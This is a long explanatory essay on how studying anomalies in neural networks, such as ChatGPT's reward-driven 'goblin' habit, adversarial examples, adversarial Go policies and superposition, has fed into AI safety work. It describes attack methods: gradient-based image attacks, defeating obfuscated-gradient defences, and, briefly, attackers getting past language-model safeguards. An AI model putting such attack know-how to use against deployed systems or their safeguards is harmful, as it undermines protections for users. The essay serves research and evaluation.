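# When studying strange behaviour in neural networks has helped AI alignment

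## What counts as an anomaly and what counts as a payoff

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from written instructions. Its developers choose the structure, the data and the training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can build a network without understanding the mechanisms it learns, and almost always do. Networks therefore keep surprising the people who build them. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some have spent months or years studying these surprises, often before anyone could say whether they mattered.

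One recent surprise was how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin". In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. Mentioning a goblin in a metaphor is harmless, so it was far from obvious that the cause was worth months of investigation.

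Laboratories now answer that kind of question more strictly than they used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team studies what happens inside networks. The team long aimed for a full account of their mechanisms, but it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

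### The parts of a network

A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The weights are some of the network's parameters, the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed while the finished model runs. A neuron's output is called its activation. Researchers use the same word for the other numbers a network computes along the way, all of which depend on the input.

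Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in a form that, without a rescaling step, comes to this:

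stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This makes a transformer easier to study, because researchers can examine what each component contributed to the sum.

Each layer's neurons are in its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. An activation of 3 adds a vector three times as long as an activation of 1 does, in the same direction. Directions matter because a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a single neuron.

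Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their basic job as retrieving relevant information from the residual streams. For each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one, which gives each of them a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes information from the tokens in those proportions and writes the result into the current token's stream. Because the weights always sum to 1, a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when nothing in the text is relevant.

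Training loss measures how wrong a network is on its training examples, and training changes the parameters step by step to lower it. Test performance is how well the network does on examples that its developers held back from training. In large-scale training, the two normally improve together. A network that fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones has overfitted. Grokking, in which good test performance arrives long after a perfect training score, surprised people because it breaks the usual pattern.

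Developers usually continue training a model after the first round. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores the model's own answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent.

### What makes an observation an anomaly

An anomaly is a repeatable observation about a network that conflicts with what informed researchers expected. A 2019 workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, similarly defined deep learning phenomena as "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets" that can be "isolated and analyzed". *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) quotes this definition and makes the conflict with expectations explicit. It then limits its own argument to phenomena that seldom appear in practical systems, which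 would exclude the goblins.

The workshop's organisers, Sedghi, Bengio and colleagues, asked in *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena* for "precise, reproducible phenomena" and for work that describes them quantitatively and then replicates or falsifies them. This standard separates an anomaly from noise. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong, met it early. As *When the state of the art is ahead of the state of understanding* recounts, Szegedy and colleagues found that an alteration made to fool one image network also fooled another trained on a different subset of images, so the effect was not a fluke of one training run.

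Some well-known observations are supported by much less evidence. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, and other researchers published a circuit from an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was the only such circuit the group showed. Cammarata never saw another, knows of no other published example, and now thinks the group misread this one. Even if the original reading was right, one example is weak evidence for a claim about networks in general.

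Stating a finding precisely matters as much as repeating it. Researchers commonly find that many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead measured how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The two findings are compatible, but they look contradictory when worded loosely.

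An ordinary bug is a mistake in code, data or settings that makes a system depart from its design. OpenAI contrasts ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins with familiar bugs, which show up as a sharp drop in a test score or a spike in a training measurement and can be traced to a specific change. The habit appeared gradually over several models, and a cause began to appear only with GPT-5.4. A personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers without them.

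So far this is a bug, because the reward encouraged something its designers never intended. But OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, and over training the creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion without that setting. The habit had spread beyond the conditions in which training rewarded it, which is a finding about how networks generalise. The people who first counted goblins in November could not have known that they were looking at something that was partly a bug and partly an anomaly.

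The remaining distinction, between an anomaly and a failure that theory had predicted, is the hardest to apply because it depends on who knew the theory, and some cases will remain arguable. Polysemantic neurons disappointed researchers who had hoped to interpret networks one neuron at a time. Yet Sharkey and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton's theoretical work of 1981 had already suggested that a network's representations need not line up with individual neurons. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also argues that simple linear models reproduce the supposedly mysterious ways in which deep networks generalise, and that frameworks several decades old can formally explain much of this behaviour. If so, some well-known puzzles surprised mainly people who had not read the older literature. The paper leaves grokking aside, on the ground that people do not usually treat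 it as inconsistent with theory.

An anomaly can also remain after its explanation is rejected. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis for large language models, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. If superposition turned out to be wrong, the neurons would still respond to unrelated things and still need explaining.

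### Four grades of payoff

A payoff is what the study of an anomaly gave to safety work. It comes in four grades:

- An explanation. Researchers worked out, in retrospect, that a small transformer had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by means of a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves.
- An engineering use. Grokking led one group to numerical instabilities in the softmax and then to a more stable version, as Jeffares and van der Schaar report.
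- A research tool. Polysemantic neurons led interpretability researchers to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.
- A change in how models are trained, tested or audited. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words.

The grades are ordered by closeness to practice, not by importance. The goblin case reaches the last grade even though the habit was trivial, and the new tools for auditing model behaviour that OpenAI says came out of the investigation may be more useful than the fix. A more stable softmax helps anyone who trains a network, but its link to safety is indirect at best.

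Explanations need the most care, since almost any study can claim to have produced one. Sharkey and colleagues offer a usable standard, which is that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. Their examples include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how it will act in untested situations. An explanation that doesn't help with any such goal may be true but of little use to safety work.

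### When an anomaly deserves the credit

A use counts as a payoff of studying an anomaly only if it can be traced back to the study and there is reason to think it would not have come about anyway. A citation is weak evidence of that link, because authors cite famous curiosities as background. The evidence is stronger if the later method contains a part that came from the earlier study, or if its developers describe how the study led them to the method.

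The other condition is counterfactual value, meaning how much would have been lost or delayed had nobody studied the anomaly. Sparse autoencoders show that a clear chain from anomaly to payoff doesn't guarantee much counterfactual value. Researchers turned to them because single neurons were so hard to read, but Barez and colleagues stress that the method builds directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, going back at least to a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. The anomaly gave people a reason to apply an existing technique to language models, so its counterfactual value is however long they would otherwise have taken to think of that.

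Delay can still do damage. OpenAI would surely have looked into the goblins eventually, because its employees noticed them immediately in GPT-5.5. But that model had started training before anyone found the root cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its prompt to curb mentions of the creatures. A full investigation in November might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5. That is a modest gain, but investigating early could keep a harmful habit out of a model in the same way.

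Another clue is whether an anomaly was discovered more than once. Double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows, got its name in a 2019 paper, though Jeffares and van der Schaar note that others had noticed it earlier. When several people find the same thing independently, no single sighting can have been essential, but the later study may still have been essential if the earlier sightings led nowhere.

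The counterfactual value of studying an anomaly can even be negative. Cammarata argues that the misread evidence for superposition pushed the field away from examining networks directly and towards training second models to untangle them. If that is right, some of the work that looks like a payoff slowed the field down.

### Why famous successes cannot give a success rate

A list of anomalies that led to something useful doesn't show how often studying anomalies helps. Ten successes would be half of the total if researchers had studied twenty anomalies, but one in two hundred if they had studied two thousand. Judging a strategy only by the successes that are remembered is survivorship bias, and it is hard to avoid here because researchers often publish nothing about an anomaly that led to nothing useful.

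The distortion can be large. If 5% of anomalies pay off, and a payoff makes an anomaly ten times as likely to be remembered, then successes will make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, of the remembered anomalies. Fame also makes a payoff more likely, because a well-known anomaly attracts more people who might find a use for it.

Counting papers does not solve this problem. Jeffares and van der Schaar found that the original papers on double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis (the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have trained just as well alone) had a total of 7,272 citations by June 2025. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference alone, 149 accepted papers mentioned at least one of the three. These figures measure attention to phenomena that Jeffares and van der Schaar chose partly for their popularity, so they exclude any that nobody followed up.

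Individual cases can still show that a payoff is possible, how it came about and how long it took. Estimating how often anomalies lead to payoffs requires a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. The programme of the 2019 workshop comes fairly close. It included talks on whether all layers of a network matter equally and on how recurrent networks keep track of sentiment, along with a session for crowdsourcing new phenomena. Following up every item would give a count that includes the failures, though only for observations the organisers had already thought worth including.

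## Attack experiments: adversarial examples

Few anomalies have been studied as much as adversarial examples. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, counted more than 9,000 papers about them published over ten years. Most of the evidence comes from attack experiments, in which someone searches for an input that makes a trained network fail. In Carlini's example, an image network correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

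Work on adversarial examples, such as a picture of a cat altered so that a classifier labels it guacamole, changed how researchers test AI systems. It also produced a long series of defences that did not work. Carlini admits that nobody is going to use the cat picture in a real attack.

### An effect left in a drawer

Christian Szegedy, a computer vision researcher, discovered adversarial examples in 2011 but didn't publish the finding for almost two years. He blames laziness in an interview with Scale AI (*Christian Szegedy*). He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but never wrote it. Then a colleague, Wojciech Zaremba, proposed a joint paper on several oddities. Other contributors dropped out, some because their material did not seem interesting enough, and *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) ended up mostly about adversarial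 examples.

Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network give a chosen wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarises the results. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. An altered image often fooled networks with other designs too. Even softmax regression, a simple model with no hidden layers, was vulnerable. Training on altered images made a network somewhat better, but making each image took so much computation that the method was impractical.

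Szegedy's discovery of adversarial examples probably made only a small difference, because others would have found them soon anyway. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues beside Szegedy's among the early attacks on image models, and cites 2004 work on fooling spam filters.

### Many small changes that add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear.

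Their argument starts with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score the same way. If the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by

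ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so n = 150,528. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a logistic classifier, which converts a score into a probability, moving the score from −2.95 to +2.95 raises the model's confidence in a label from 5% to 95%.

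Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, changes with random signs typically move the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than deliberately chosen ones. A model's output can therefore be stable under random noise and still change greatly under a deliberate change of the same size.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. This suggested an attack that needs only one gradient calculation instead of Szegedy's long optimisation. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, and then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. On GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, a shift the size of the smallest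 brightness step was enough to change the label of a photograph. On handwritten digits, the researchers used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but leaves the digits easy for people to read. A softmax classifier got 99.9% of these digits wrong. A maxout network, a deeper model, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

This attack's success helped keep the linear explanation popular, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since an attack can work for reasons its inventors did not have in mind. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path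 between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. A looser version may survive, because counting boundaries does not show how sharply the network's behaviour changes at each one.

The explanation had already been useful by then. With a fast attack, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly, a method known as adversarial training. This reduced the maxout network's error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. An enlarged version also did better on ordinary digits, with an error rate of about 0.78%, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. But when the adversarially trained network did misclassify an adversarial example, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

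Adversarial training is a clear engineering use of this research, and it took only a few steps to reach. Szegedy's group had the idea of training on adversarial examples, and the linear explanation led to the attack that generated them with little enough computation to make the training practical.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks were doing what their training rewarded. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. They hypothesised that photographs contain many useful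 features that are not robust, which are faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label. Ordinary training favours anything predictive, so networks learn to depend on these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change.

To test this, the researchers built a training set in which every image looks mislabelled. For each image, they chose a different class, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the original network, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats.

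In one version, the target class was random. In the other, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see would learn to give wrong answers. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
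| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained only on wrongly labelled images classified more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, even when the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. Random guessing would get 10% right.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, using an adversarially trained network to build a training set that kept mainly the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on that set produced networks with good accuracy and a fair amount of robustness, so vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the data as well as the training method. The hypothesis also accounts for Szegedy's most puzzling result, that one altered image can fool many networks. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar faint patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from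 the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

The online journal Distill then invited other researchers to check the work and published six comments. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that every attempt to replicate the experiments succeeded. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment independently.

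Their objections were about what the results meant. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations carried faint traces of features people can see. A linear classifier restricted to robust features and trained on the random-label images reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so such traces explain some of that version's success. When trained on the images with fixed wrong labels, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result with fixed wrong labels is therefore better evidence than the random-label result, even though it is lower.

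Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples by altering images to push one network towards a wrong answer and ten others towards the right one. The images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, a network trained on them scored 2.5% on real data, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. These examples seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

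Nakkiran added a toy problem with no hidden patterns, in which a network had to tell black images from white ones. A simple classifier can do this reliably even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and once a network had learned to fit those too, an attacker could change its answer on almost every test image by changing each pixel by 0.01.

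In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some do, so better, bug-free training will not remove the problem. That is a fair defence of the experiments, but less so of the original paper's title. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) set a harder test, that a network should be able to learn good general representations from these features alone if they are as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. No single cause explains every adversarial example, and researchers have proposed others, including superposition.

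Even a partial explanation of adversarial examples is useful for safety work. Researchers used it to predict which network designs an attack would transfer to, and to make networks more robust by changing only their training data. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that interpretability is limited as long as a network relies on patterns people cannot perceive, because no account of its reasoning can then be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

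### Defences that hid the problem

Most researchers were more interested in removing adversarial examples than in explaining them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and none came with a mathematical guarantee.

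Seven of the defences had the same flaw. The usual attacks follow the gradient, and these defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Some cleaned the image before passing it to the network, using a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran this step as normal but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The approximation works because a cleaned image is nearly the same as the original. Other defences altered the image at random, and for these the attack averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

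Six of the seven failed completely, with accuracy under attack of 9% or less, and the other failed in part. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, by Madry and colleagues, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Its training procedure solves a problem with two layers:

choose parameters that minimise the average over images of [the largest loss that any permitted change can cause]

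At each step, the inner part searches for the worst change to the current images, and the outer part adjusts the network to do better on the changed images. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the inventors' claims about the method, but they noted that it was hard to apply to datasets as large as ImageNet and that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

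The more lasting result was adaptive evaluation, the standard that a defence must be tested against attacks designed specifically for it. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack failed because it was faulty, not because the network was robust. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so one that doesn't is working badly. Another sign is random guessing finding failures that a gradient search missed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow, Madry and others, set out principles for rigorous evaluations. This change in how people test models is the last grade of payoff, and it came directly from attack experiments.

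Not everyone followed the published standard. In the same talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a recent defence from a top security conference. The defended network scored 92% on ordinary images, and its accuracy rose under the attack from its original evaluation, which should have been a warning. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

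Carlini's reason for recommending this kind of testing to alignment researchers applies even when there is no attacker. If someone deliberately trying to make a system misbehave cannot do so, the system is unlikely to misbehave by chance. A deliberate search can therefore help estimate the worst case, which average accuracy on a test set does not measure.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Such weaknesses can persist as systems become more capable. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

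Adversarial policies trained against the Go program KataGo won by drawing it into serious blunders, not by playing well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. It was also simple enough for human experts to learn and use to beat superhuman programs consistently without computer help.

Wang and colleagues found the core vulnerability even in versions of KataGo adversarially trained against this attack. Such training can teach a network to recognise the examples it has seen without correcting the underlying error, so success against a known attack is poor evidence that the network will withstand a new one.

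It is unclear how much of the Go result to credit to earlier work on adversarial images, such as the guacamole cat. The Go attack changes no pixels and uses only legal moves, so it shares only a general approach with the image work, that of holding a strong system fixed and training something to find its failures. Game players have always looked for their opponents' weaknesses, and somebody might have tried this without Szegedy's work. Still, the Go study gives safety researchers a clear example, which the images did not, of a system that is far above human level on average but that people can reliably beat.

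### What an attack cannot measure

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but it does not show how often the failure would occur in normal use. For some systems that rate is extremely low. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and others trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so there had to be points on the spheres that it would misclassify.

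If a system makes no errors in ten million random trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 in 10 million. That may be good enough for some uses, but a system that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to 300 times daily at that rate, and an attacker who knows which inputs cause errors can make it fail every time. A safety case for a widely used system therefore needs both random sampling, to estimate the error rate, and attack experiments, to find inputs that an attacker could exploit.

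The importance of a failure also depends on whether anyone would exploit it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences against image attacks mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Goodfellow, a co-author, had done much to start the research on these attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly to the standard rules, which give the attacker an image and allow only changes too small to notice. Real attackers seldom have to work under such rules. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with obvious cropping or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues set out a range of more realistic rules, from changes that must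 preserve the content to inputs with no restrictions. They asked anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem to name at least one plausible situation in which those rules apply.

This criticism weakens the claim that defences against small changes made deployed systems safer. It does less to weaken the scientific case, which Gilmer and colleagues explicitly excluded from their criticism. Rando and colleagues add that resistance to tiny changes was always necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A system that fails on changes too small to see is unlikely to withstand an attacker who can make any change.

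Gilmer and colleagues also connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. This may be the more important link to alignment, because the optimiser does not have to be malicious.

### Robustness in 2026

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Rando and colleagues describe the original problem, robustness to small changes, as largely unsolved after a decade of work. In his talk, Carlini tracks the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. When a stronger standard attack called AutoAttack appeared in 2020, the record seemed to be rising steadily. At that rate it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but progress levelled off over the next four years.

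The robustness that researchers have achieved has usually reduced accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring this loss. Ilyas and colleagues' theory gives one reason for it, which is that a network that has to ignore fragile but predictive patterns gives up real information. They also describe cases in which a network could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss is not inevitable. Robustness also does not guarantee that a network groups things as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also presents adversarial examples as an unsolved problem.

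Much of the field has meanwhile moved on to language models, where an attacker tries to get past a model's safeguards and obtain harmful output. Rando and colleagues think this has made matters worse in three ways:

- The problem is harder to define. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write.
- It is harder to solve. Text comes in separate tokens rather than smoothly adjustable pixels, which makes gradients much less helpful. At the time of writing, people still found worse failures by hand than automated searches did, so developers could not simply generate the strongest attacks and train against them.
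- Evaluation is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes of its own. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

Rando and colleagues discuss several serious replies. The field may look stuck only because it has finally taken on real security problems. A language model's task may also be easier in one respect, since it should never give certain instructions in any context, while an image network must still output "guacamole" when shown real guacamole. Newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and layers of safeguards around a model have clearly protected users. Rando and colleagues accept much of this but answer that the gains are mainly in the average case. Most models still produce harmful output under a determined attack, and complicated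 layers of safeguards make it hard for outsiders to find out how well a model is protected.

They propose separating two kinds of work. Showing that a deployed system can do harm is valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. Researchers seeking scientific understanding should choose small, well-defined problems, as the image researchers did. Carlini draws a more cautious lesson from the same history. He advises alignment researchers to choose problems that do not depend on solving adversarial examples, because anyone who has to do that first will probably fail.

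## Small-model experiments: superposition and the tools it led to

Attack experiments mostly probe a network from the outside. Researchers found the next anomaly in the years before 2020, when they looked inside image networks and tried to interpret them one neuron at a time. This partly worked. In the early layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, many neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a curve. Other neurons respond to unrelated things, and one often-cited example responds to both cats' legs and cars.

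These polysemantic neurons make a network hard to inspect. If one neuron responds to both lies and recipes, an auditor can't tell from its activity alone whether the model is deceiving someone or discussing a recipe. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the problem looked worse in language models, where neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare.

Earlier interpretability papers had already speculated about superposition as an explanation, and it is closely related to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. But Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that a trained network uses superposition, so they looked for one in networks small enough to understand completely.

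In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates small overlaps could therefore store far more features than it has neurons. These overlaps cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it can look slightly active too.

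### A network with known features

The toy model takes a list of n numbers, x, and treats each number as the strength of one feature. In a real image network a feature might be a floppy ear. Here the features mean nothing, but the researchers know exactly what they are. Each one is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

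h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points along each of those directions. The bias b shifts each result up or down, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance I for each feature:

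L = sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Storing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature, but the interference adds at least as much error. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns it into zero.

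Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on 20 features of decreasing importance, with five dimensions to hold them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the five most important. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to store less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually every feature shared its space with others. Each pair needs only one dimension, because a positive number can stand for one feature and a negative number for the other. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that as two such features become sparser, a ReLU can recover almost all of their variation, while any purely linear readout misses at least half of it.

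A network with two features and one dimension can store the first feature, the second, or both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each choice and found that the best choice changes suddenly as sparsity or importance crosses a threshold. Trained networks matched the calculation. When the researchers gave a larger network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They thought this geometry might be too elegant to hold for networks in general.

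### Five features in two dimensions

In two dimensions, each feature's direction can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

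Take arrows of length 1. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. Arrows two places apart are at 144°, so they overlap by about −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active, with a value of 1, the readings for the five features before the bias and the ReLU are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves both neighbours at 0.31, even though they are absent. A bias of −0.31 would remove them too, but it would also reduce feature 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by making the arrows longer. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature with value 1 comes out as 1 and its neighbours as 0. Weaker values then come out too low. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.28. A smaller bias, which lets a little interference through, does better on average.

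The formulas give the average squared error for each arrangement when exactly one of five equally important features is active and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 0.200 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 0.067 |
| Pentagon, arrows of length 1, no bias | 0.064 |
| Pentagon, squared length 1.25, bias −0.25 | 0.018 |

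Without a bias, the pentagon is barely better than dropping the fifth feature. The small negative bias makes the fifth feature clearly worth storing.

The arrangement breaks down when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at 1, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly at feature 2. Before any bias is added, the network outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Two or more features coincide in about 2% of inputs if each is active 5% of the time, but in 81% if each is active half the time. At that rate, the errors outweigh the benefit of representing all five features.

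### What carries over to a large network

The toy model so far has directions but no neurons that could be polysemantic, so Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which lets each of its dimensions be treated as a neuron. They trained this network on ten features with five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When they were active 5% to 8% of the time, every neuron responded to several. This reproduces the original anomaly, but slightly artificially, because the network gains nothing from the extra ReLU and avoids using it when it can. The researchers then trained a network to compute absolute values, a task that does need the ReLU, to argue that networks can also calculate with features in superposition.

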